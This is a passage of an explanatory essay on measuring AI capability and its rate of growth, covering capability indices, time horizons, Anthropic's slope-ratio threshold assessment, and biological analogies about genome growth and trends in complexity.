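where d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. This allows two test-takers to change places. Suppose a person has abilities of 2 and 0 on the first two axes, and an AI model has 0 and 2. On a test that draws only on the first axis, with a weight and difficulty of 1 and no guessing, the person should score 73% and the model 27%. On a similar test of the second axis, the scores are reversed.

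The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that drew on it most exclusively:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
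| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly saturated | Unknown, because no frontier model took them |

The models' lead over experts in science is less impressive than it looks, because the tests reward knowing a little about every part of a subject rather than being able to do research in it. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81%, while people with a doctorate in the field scored only 43%.

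The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than the one-dimensional version did. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six per test-taker, and many different sets of axes fitted these scores equally well. Repeated runs of the calculation agreed on the axes only after the researchers added two assumptions. They required some groups of people to be at least as good as others on every axis, so that an expert could never rank below a skilled generalist. They also assumed that each new model in a family improved on the one before, unless the scores indicated otherwise.

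Unlike in Epoch's own index, some of the measured rise over time may come from the second assumption rather than from the scores, especially for recent models with few results.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis, though they fitted the scores as well as the other six. Those four placed the best models below the average adult in fluid intelligence, while the other six placed them above. The data therefore could not show whether the best models had overtaken ordinary people at abstract puzzles.

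ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that same month, reports a score of 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles whose goals the model has to work out for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that the score was 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Scores on a test of "fluid intelligence" may therefore depend heavily on how much the surrounding software lets a model remember.

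### Profiles based on human psychology

In September 2026, two executives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI Society pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. Two groups of researchers had already proposed definitions that begin with a list of human abilities.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of mental tests. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each up to ten points, and adapted tests for people to score two models:

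| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two totals, so no model from that year had an official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott forecast a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028.

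The table shows why the profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 overall but gained none for storing long-term memories, which would include learning a user's preferences and applying them in later conversations. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten scores lets strengths hide such gaps, and proposes a total that rewards balance. A simple way to penalise gaps is to take the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, but a single zero would then make the total zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

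Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes scoring abilities separately, without a total. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

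Nobody has yet produced such a profile for a real model. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a contest to build the missing tests.

The percentage of people a system outperforms is easy to understand, but it would stop rising once the system beat everyone in the sample. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale also stops, by design, at the level of a well-educated adult. Both measure the distance to a human standard, whereas ADeLe's scales could in principle continue upwards.

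### Generality without a list of abilities

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo, who later worked on ADeLe, and his colleagues proposed a way to measure how general a system is without naming its abilities. They split what people usually call "general intelligence" into capability, which is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and generality, which is how consistently it does all the tasks up to that difficulty.

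Both come from a curve ψ(h), the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. If M is the area under h·ψ(h), which gives more weight to success on harder tasks, then the spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S. A system that does everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has no spread, so its generality is infinite.

Suppose one system succeeds at every task up to difficulty 6. Another fails completely in one field, which supplies a quarter of the tasks at every difficulty, but succeeds at everything else up to difficulty 8. Its success rate is 75% from 0 to 8, so both systems have a capability of 6. But the second has a spread of about 3.5 and a generality of 0.29. The gap lowers its generality even if nobody has identified the field in which it fails. A third system that did every task up to difficulty 2 would be far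 less capable than the second but fully general.

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capable individuals could be very specialised. Ordinary tests tend to hide this because their makers remove questions that nearly everyone answers correctly. Without these questions, a model that solves difficult problems but fails at simple ones will look more general than it is.

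The measure still requires a common scale of difficulty and a fair selection of tasks. If a zoologist measured difficulty by the number of neurons a task requires, a clam might do nearly all the easy tasks and so count as general but not very capable. If the zoologist chose tasks only from a cat's life, the clam would fail at every level of difficulty. So the measure replaces the list of abilities with a list of tasks, which is no easier to choose.

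### Human abilities as a list for machines

A list of human abilities could mislead evaluators of AI, much as a list of human functions would mislead a zoologist studying a clam. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, which finds the dimensions on which test-takers differ, so it describes differences between people. An ability that all people have to about the same degree would hardly show up in such an analysis, even if AI models differed greatly in it.

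The schemes disagree about which abilities to include. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and speed a tenth of the total each. Zhou and colleagues leave both out because they consider them uninformative for AI systems. Without these two abilities, the Hendrycks total would be 27.5% for GPT-4 and 62.5% for GPT-5, and the gap between the models would grow from 30 points to 35. Burnell and colleagues also exclude speed from their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it separately.

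Even where an ability belongs on the list, a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. A memory test works only if the people taking it cannot look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues note that if an AI system can search the internet, the same test measures its ability to search. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether adapted human tests measure the same property in machines, and argues that decades of evidence from people cannot answer it.

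AI systems also have abilities that people lack. Some perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and some generate images directly. Language models take in text without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues include this way of taking in text in their list of abilities, and they expect later versions of the list to need others. For now, if an AI system gained an entirely new ability, its profile might not change.

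Inferring the dimensions from AI scores avoids relying on human psychology, but the dimensions then depend on which benchmarks people have built. For example, one axis of the four-axis index represents older question-answering tests, which are a category of test rather than an ability anyone would have proposed in advance. We can choose between lists of dimensions by comparing how well they predict which unfamiliar tasks a model will fail. A dimension is worth keeping if leaving it out makes those predictions worse. By that standard, about six of ADeLe's 18 dimensions could be enough, at least on the benchmarks it covers.

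## Whether the measures can show how fast capability is growing

An index or a profile can be used to rank a new model above an old one. Showing that progress has sped up also requires comparing the sizes of two gains. That comparison needs an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card (a developer's report on a new model), includes results that show how much depends on the unit. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026 the company ran this test on ten of its models under the same conditions. Three of them came out roughly six months apart:

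| Model | Release | Speedup | Training time left | Times the training time was halved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3.95 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.45 | 6.1% | 4.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 69.61 | 1.4% | 6.1 |

The speedup rose by 12.5 in the first interval and 53 in the second, which looks like acceleration. The training time left fell by 19 percentage points and then by less than five, which looks like a slowdown. The number of halvings rose by about two each time, which looks like steady progress. All three columns come from the same results and rank the models in the same order, and nothing in the test justifies treating any one of them as the measure of capability.

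### Lewis's argument

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem. A score must track the ability the test measures, and that ability must track whatever we care about. Both relationships can be rough if we only want to rank systems, but they must be very close if we want to compare the sizes of the gaps between systems.

Some measures are tightly linked to the ability they measure. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps a footballer, but equal gains in speed do not mean equal gains in footballing ability.

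In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the size of a step comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. The scores themselves do not require this. Suppose we replace each model's capability C with K = e^C, and each benchmark's difficulty D with E = e^D. The expected score becomes

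K^a / (K^a + E^a),

where a is the slope, and this formula predicts exactly the same scores as Epoch's. But when C rises in a straight line, K rises exponentially. No benchmark result could show which of the two is the right measure of capability, because both fit every result equally well.

Lewis thinks that choosing among the usual curves matters little for the broad trend. Replacing each model's index value with its rank barely changes the trend, since the two correlate at about 0.97. He worries more that people build benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the measuring instrument changes along with what it measures. If progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models within ever narrower ranges of ability, the index could keep rising at the same pace. The statistical method can correct for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing just in position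 and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

Educational researchers have the same difficulty when they link tests for children of different ages on one scale. Depending on the method, the children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down. They may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of them tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

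### Minutes as a unit of capability

METR measures time horizons in minutes, and Lewis objects that minutes are not equal units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes. If every minute represents the same gain, the 426-minute increase between these two models is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the increase is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any measure that grows exponentially will keep producing comparisons like this.

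On a logarithmic scale, the horizon grew by more than eight doublings from one minute to Opus 4.5, and by another 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the raw score, which is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each additional 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling. The same results can therefore be described as exponential growth in the horizon or as steady growth in the raw score.

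Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Lewis might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. The measured length of a task also depends on who METR times. Its own staff were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. This difference would leave the doubling time unchanged only if the factor were the same for short and long tasks.

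Lewis accepts that preferring the logarithm is partly a matter of taste, since employers pay for work by the hour. A falling doubling time is stronger evidence of acceleration than exponential growth alone, because the trend then bends upwards whether measured in minutes or in doublings. It still might not bend upwards in every other reasonable unit.

### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI defends its index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, though it concedes that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. It treats a change in the index's trend as a real change of pace. Its best evidence is that several measures sped up at about the same time, in 2024. The index has risen more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for earlier models. Time horizons and a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks also began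 rising faster around then, though scores on WeirdML, a single benchmark, did not.

A sudden break of this kind is harder to dismiss than a smooth curve. Suppose an index y rises at a rate s₁ just before the break and s₂ just after it, and we convert the index to new units with a smooth, increasing function f. The rates become f′(y)s₁ and f′(y)s₂, so their ratio does not change. Taking the logarithm or exponential of the index would bend the lines on either side of the break but leave the corner between them. A poor choice of units can therefore create or hide gradual acceleration, but it can create a corner only if the scale itself has one at that level of capability.

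Lewis's explanation is that the scales have such a corner. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers trained reasoning models to have. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. The new tests may also have shifted the index's measure of general capability towards the strengths of the new models.

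METR's original set of tasks also mixes two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single short actions in software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many actions in sequence. A model that improves from 95% to 98% on single actions gains three points on a test of single actions. On tasks that require 20 such actions in a row, the same improvement raises its success rate from 36% to 67%. METR fits one slope to all the tasks, so steady improvement could look like a faster trend once models reach the longer ones. Oddly, Lewis found that changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passes every short task it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, as we would expect if a single curve is fitted to two kinds of task.

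If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon agree because both switched to reasoning tests at about the same point, and WeirdML shows no acceleration because its content did not change. He calls the evidence far from conclusive. The new tests came in with the first reasoning models, so a real acceleration would have appeared at the same time. WeirdML is only one benchmark, and reasoning may help less with its unusual problems. The switch also cannot explain why the doubling time has shortened further since, because recent models are far beyond the short actions. But METR had added much longer tasks by the time it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the kind of task it measures may have changed again.

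### A slope ratio in use

In April 2026 Anthropic used a trend of this kind when it assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It took its own version of the Epoch index and kept only the models that had set a new high. It then chose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one line up to that model and another from it onwards, and divided the second slope by the first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the results for three breakpoints:

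| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio varies because the same jump is spread over different lengths of time. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores six points above the trend line. If the second line starts from the old trend two months before the new model, it must climb 8.5 points in those two months, or 51 points a year, which is 3.4 times the old rate. If it starts six months before, it climbs 13.5 points in half a year, and the ratio is 1.8. If it starts a full year before, the ratio is 1.4. With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, Anthropic's second line covered only the two months between that model and Mythos Preview.

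When the second line covers a short period, an error in a model's value also has a larger effect on the ratio. In the two-month example, lowering the new model's value by three points cuts the ratio from 3.4 to 2.2. An error of that size is plausible for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later estimate was 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8, and in April few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

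Even that interval may be too narrow. Anthropic produced its intervals by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the samples overlapped heavily. If the index were a simple average of independent scores, this method would give an interval only about half as wide as one that fully accounted for chance in which benchmarks exist. The method also cannot reveal a bias shared by all the benchmarks. Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. To test the ratio, the company removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend.

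### Why Anthropic credited people

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. It considered its most direct evidence to be interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who had made them without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. It also considered this evidence the hardest to support in public because the details were secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

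The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever helped to build that model, so it cannot show how much the model itself will speed up later work.

The third reason was that a rise in productivity speeds up progress by a smaller proportion. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but testing promising ideas in large experiments still required computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would require an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold uplift would increase it by only about 30%.

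The company looked into early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

These arguments are about causes, and none requires the index to have equal steps. The slope ratio drew attention to a possible acceleration, but the decision was based on interviews, staff estimates and experience with the model. Outsiders can check the ratio's method much more easily than the interviews.

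### A jump or a change of pace

One high value could reflect either a single jump or a lasting change of pace, and scores from later models can help show which. In June, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview in the same calculation. A rise of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 points a year, close to the old trend. The rise would have been about five points at a rate of 28.8 points a year, and nearly 12 at 67.4. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, so the result is strong evidence against the rate of 67.4 but does not rule out 28.8. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had shifted upwards without becoming steeper.

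The scores of the next models fit that interpretation. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 in September. Growth of 28.8 points a year from Mythos Preview would have led to a score of about 171 by September. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, so values from different months are not strictly comparable, but it says the shifts this causes are well within the reported error.

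The evidence was still mixed, and Anthropic called it "not conclusive". Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed on the old trend, whereas Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. Opus 5 also had the highest score Anthropic had yet measured, but by a margin well within the error, so Anthropic did not count it as a new frontier model and the slope ratios stayed the same. Including it would probably have lowered them, because it scored so little above Mythos 5. In September, although the index was flat, Anthropic cited early signs of a potential acceleration from its August risk report. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend on Epoch's public index, but only later models can show whether that was another single jump.

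### Extending a trend in genomes backwards

Biologists have had a similar dispute about a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) plots the genome sizes of major groups of organisms against the dates when those groups first appeared. It counts only functional DNA and leaves out repeated sequences, because total DNA tracks complexity poorly. The points lie close to a line on which genome size doubles every 376 million years. The paper compares this growth with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, but extending the comparison to AI indices is an interpretation. Extended back to a single base pair, the line puts the origin of life at 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the paper concludes that life began elsewhere.

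This conclusion holds only if the doubling time stayed roughly constant through billions of years for which there are no data. The smallest bacterial genome considered has about 500,000 base pairs, which is 19 doublings from a single base pair. To fit those doublings into the 500 million years after the Earth cooled, genomes would have had to double every 26 million years, about 14 times as fast as they did later.

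Sharov and Gordon gave reasons to expect a steady rate. Existing genes help new ones become established, supply the copies from which new genes evolve, and create new roles for them to fill, so a genome should grow at a rate proportional to its size. During sudden changes in the fossil record, organisms mostly reused abilities they already had, and these changes lasted millions of years rather than billions. They thought evolution would, if anything, have been slower at the start, before cells could copy genes reliably. But they estimated that genomes had doubled two to three times as fast in eukaryotes as in bacteria and archaea. They took this as a sign that life might be even older than the line suggested. The difference also shows that the rate can change, which weakens any extrapolation from a single rate.

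Sharov had published an earlier version in 2006, *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*. In a review printed with it, the biologist Eugene Koonin wrote that the approach provided no support for an early date. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, then reanalysed the data. They added a 95% prediction interval, which widens as the line moves away from the data, and corrected for errors in the dates. Random errors in dates make a fitted line flatter, and a flatter line reaches one base pair further back in time. To undo this, they multiplied the slope by

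λ = 1 + σ_w² / σ_b²,

where σ_w is the typical error in a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. They estimated these at 0.5 and 1.36 billion years, which gives a λ of about 1.14. The corrected interval just includes 4.5 billion years.

The data are therefore compatible with an origin on Earth but do not favour one. The corrected line still reaches a single base pair about 8.5 billion years ago. Marzban and colleagues calculated that moving that date to 4.5 billion years ago would require a λ of about 2.7, which implies typical dating errors of 1.8 billion years. They also object, more basically, that genomes could have grown at very different rates in the distant past, which no correction to a straight line can allow for.

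### Seven lines that agree

Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, extended the approach to seven features, including genome length, number of genes, cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell. Juckett projected each back to a simple starting point, such as a strand of DNA with 100 units. The resulting dates for the origin of life ranged from 7.2 to 10.5 billion years ago, with a mean of 8.6 billion. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) treats this result as support for Sharov and Gordon, whose line had only eight data points.

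The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The seven features describe many of the same kinds of organism and rely on similar estimated dates, and the line for the energy needed to build a cell has only four points. Juckett also assumed that complexity grows at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. If that is wrong, all seven dates could be off in the same direction. The apparent acceleration of AI in 2024 is open to similar doubt because the measures that show it cover many of the same models and may all reflect a change in the tests.

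Juckett, who calls the analysis speculative, defends the method with an example from computing. A line fitted to the number of transistors on microprocessors, extended back to one transistor, reaches 1949, close to when the transistor was invented. The example shows that such an extrapolation can work, but we can check it only because people recorded the date of the invention. There is no such record for the origin of life.

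### Running the same tasks on every model

Lewis compares AI measurement to the early study of temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly. Scientists reached a true scale only by improving their theories and instruments together. They could also check any thermometer against fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water.

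The closest equivalent in AI would be a set of anchor tasks that evaluators run on every model. This would not by itself supply equal steps, as the test of training speed shows. But it could help settle the argument over 2024, because a sudden change in a trend's slope remains under any smooth change of units. If evaluators ran the same tasks on models from before and after 2024 and the change in slope remained, new benchmarks could not have caused it. The tasks would also have to be similar in kind from the easiest to the hardest. METR already ran one set of tasks on all its models, and Lewis still found a break between the short tasks and the long ones.

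Test conditions must also stay the same. Anthropic reran its test of training speed because earlier runs had used different types of processor. The rerun changed the results for the eight of ten models tested earlier by between −0.5% and +59%. This affected the apparent pace of progress. Mythos Preview's speedup was 41% greater than Opus 4.6's in the earlier results and 98% greater in the rerun.

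Even under identical conditions, test scores can understate what a model can do. In the same rerun, Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of 32.6, compared with 50.7 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would report a large fall in capability, when the main change was in how long the model kept trying.

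Anchor tasks are useful only if evaluators keep running them, and developers have little reason to continue once the results no longer inform their decisions. Anthropic did not run its set of automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already exceeded the best human results on many of them. A developer that keeps its old models can still fill the gap later by giving them a new test, whereas biologists cannot go back and sequence the genomes of the first cells.

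## Whether capabilities accumulate or are gained and lost

A rising index shows that the best AI models are getting better, but not whether each new model can still do what earlier ones could. Biologists have argued for decades about a similar gap between the maximum complexity of life and what happens in individual lineages. The most complex animal alive today is more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, and would be even if most lineages had lost complexity as often as they gained it.

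### Passive and driven trends

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how this could happen in his book *Full House* (1996). Life began near the simplest form that can survive, so lineages could spread out only towards greater complexity. Gould compared this to a random walk beside a wall. Someone who steps towards the wall as often as away from it will still tend to end up farther from it, because they can't walk through it.

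McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases in complexity outnumber decreases within lineages. McShea illustrated the difference with a computer model in which each lineage can become more complex, become simpler, split or die out at every step. The model cancels any change that would take a lineage below the minimum complexity.

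A simpler version, without splitting or extinction, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum, and each is equally likely to move up or down one unit at each step. After 100 steps, the average is about 7.5 units above the minimum and the highest is usually more than 30 above it, while about 80 lineages are at the minimum. After 400 steps, the average is about 15.5 and the highest is usually above 60. The average and the highest value both keep rising although nothing favours complexity.

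Biologists have several tests for telling the two kinds of trend apart. The easiest is to look at the simplest members of a group. If they also become more complex as the group diversifies, the trend is probably driven, but if they don't, it could be either kind. Suppose the lineages in the example move up 60% of the time. After 100 steps, a few will still be within two units of the minimum, so this driven trend could look passive. The whole group moves away from the minimum only later.

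Comparing descendants with their ancestors is more informative. In a passive trend, lineages well above the minimum should become simpler as often as they become more complex.

When the ancestors are unknown, biologists can examine a subgroup far from the minimum complexity. A passive trend gives the whole group a long tail of complex species because lineages can't fall below the minimum. But a subgroup far from the minimum should spread evenly in both directions. If it has the same long tail, something is probably pushing its lineages towards greater complexity.

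### Fossils and backbones

In 1993 McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, counting a backbone as more complex the more its vertebrae differed from one another. Pobojewski's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* reports that McShea measured vertebrae in six dimensions in about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes and whales, and in their ancestors. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* puts about 30 million years between the ancestors and their descendants. Most comparisons showed no significant change in complexity. When there was a significant change, the descendant was as likely to be simpler as more complex.

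The maximum still rose over the longer history of vertebrates, since the vertebrae of mammals vary much more along the spine than those of most fish. McShea took the combination as a sign of a passive trend.

George Boyajian and Tim Lutz found a similar pattern in ammonoids, extinct relatives of the nautilus. Walls divided an ammonoid's shell into chambers, and each wall met the shell along a line that could be nearly straight or intricately folded. Boyajian and Lutz measured how convoluted this line was in 615 genera. According to Discover, the most convoluted lines belonged to later ammonoids, but a descendant's line was as likely to be simpler than its ancestor's as more complex. Genera with complex lines also didn't last longer than those with simple ones.

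Crustaceans gave a different result. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much an animal's limbs differ from one another. A lobster, for example, has antennae, jaws, claws and walking legs, while the simplest crustaceans have much the same limbs on every segment. Limb differentiation rose over time among 66 free-living groups in the fossil record. The researchers also paired 12 extinct groups from the Paleozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the index. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 10 increases in 12 pairs would occur about 2% of the time.

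This is good evidence of a driven trend, but it concerns free-living crustaceans. *First 'rule' of evolution suggests that life is destined to become more complex* (2008), a press release from the University of Bath, quotes Wills as saying most exceptions were parasites or lived in isolated places such as marine caves. Leaving out parasites removes many of the lineages most likely to have become simpler.

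Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, returned to the backbone with 1,136 living species. They ignored the shapes of the vertebrae and counted how many belong to each region of the spine. One of their indices is

H = (ln N! − Σ ln nᵢ!) / N,

where N is the total number of vertebrae and nᵢ is the number in region i. The index is higher when the regions have similar numbers. The southern long-nosed armadillo has 21 vertebrae between its skull and hips, divided 7, 9 and 5 among the neck, chest and lower back, and scores 0.92. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 32, divided 6, 23 and 3, and scores only 0.67.

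Li and colleagues used a family tree to estimate the values of the species' ancestors. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, which suggests a driven trend. But in the subgroup test, tails within subgroups accounted for only about 25% to 32% of the skew in the whole distribution, depending on the index, which suggests a passive trend. Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with a driven component.

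One backbone study measures differences in shape and the other measures how evenly the vertebrae are divided among regions, so a backbone could become simpler on one measure and more complex on the other. The studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues also had to infer the ancestors from living species, which can be particularly inaccurate when there is a trend. Fossil work described in *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* found distinct steps rather than a gradual, steady increase.

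In 1996 McShea judged that the evidence on animals as a whole supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". Researchers had mostly studied groups in which they could already see a trend, and had assumed that one structure, such as the limbs, could represent the whole animal. The crustacean study is open to both objections. Trends can also stop. In an earlier study of aquatic arthropods, the larger group that includes crustaceans, the average and maximum numbers of limb types levelled off about halfway through the past 540 million years.

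### Losing parts and genes

Many lineages have become simpler, and some of them have prospered. *Losing Complexity* (O'Malley, Wideman and Ruiz-Trillo, 2016) reviews examples from across the tree of life and attributes some major diversifications among eukaryotes to the loss of structures. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* (Wolf and Koonin, 2013) argues that genomes grow in short bursts of innovation and then shrink over much longer periods. An article in The Conversation about a study of animal genes reports that the largest gene losses occurred in two major lineages, one that includes humans and one that includes insects.

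The most extreme losses are in bacteria that live inside other organisms. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) studied one of these, *Vidania*, in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*. *Vidania* lives inside sap-sucking insects and makes amino acids for them. Its ancestor, about 263 million years ago, had at least 169 genes, 43 of them for making seven amino acids. They found no sign that any lineage had gained a gene since. In two separate lineages, the genome has shrunk to about 50,000 base pairs, with 68 protein-coding genes of known function in one and 62 in the other. Both can make only one of the seven amino acids, phenylalanine.

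The researchers also found another microbe in each of these two insects, with largely complete sets of genes for making amino acids. The partnership as a whole may therefore have kept abilities that *Vidania* lost, much as a body takes over functions that its cells lose.

A system can have fewer parts and still do as much. *Complexity by Subtraction* (McShea and Hordijk, 2013) questions the usual view that complex, useful organs such as the eye must evolve by adding parts.

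### Parts that differ for no reason

Parts can also multiply without any gain in function. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. As McShea summarises it in Duke University's *Complexity*, an organism's parts tend to become more different from one another when there is no selection or constraint. Selection or constraint may outweigh this tendency but does not remove it.

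Imagine an animal with a row of identical segments. In each generation, chance changes the length of every segment by a random amount with variance σ². If the changes are independent, the expected variance among the segments after t generations is σ²t, so they become steadily more different. If the same genes affect several segments, the changes will have some correlation ρ, and the expected variance is

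σ²(1 − ρ)t.

If the correlation is 1, the segments change together and never diverge. If it is any lower, a biologist who measured complexity by differences among parts would see complexity grow, even if the animal could do nothing new. This is a serious problem for anyone using part counts as a proxy for capability.

Chance may also add useless parts that later become hard to remove. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes a related theory, constructive neutral evolution, in which harmless mutations add structures with no function. Other structures later depend on them, so the system can no longer lose them easily.

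The philosopher Mohan Matthen objected in a review, *Biology's First Law*, that the zero-force law is clearly false without the condition about constraint and unproven with it. McShea's own backbone study found no general increase, so if the law is right, selection or constraint must have cancelled the tendency there. A law that can explain any result in this way is hard to test. To make the law more precise, McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019) gave equations for the size of the expected increase in *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law*. Researchers can then attribute any difference from that prediction to selection and constraint.

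### What a chart of AI records leaves out

Gould and McShea wrote about organisms, so applying their distinction to AI models is an interpretation. Developers try to improve their models, and new flagship models usually score higher overall than the ones they replace. In that sense the trend in total scores is driven, and no wall is needed to explain it. But a chart of record scores cannot show whether models keep their individual abilities.

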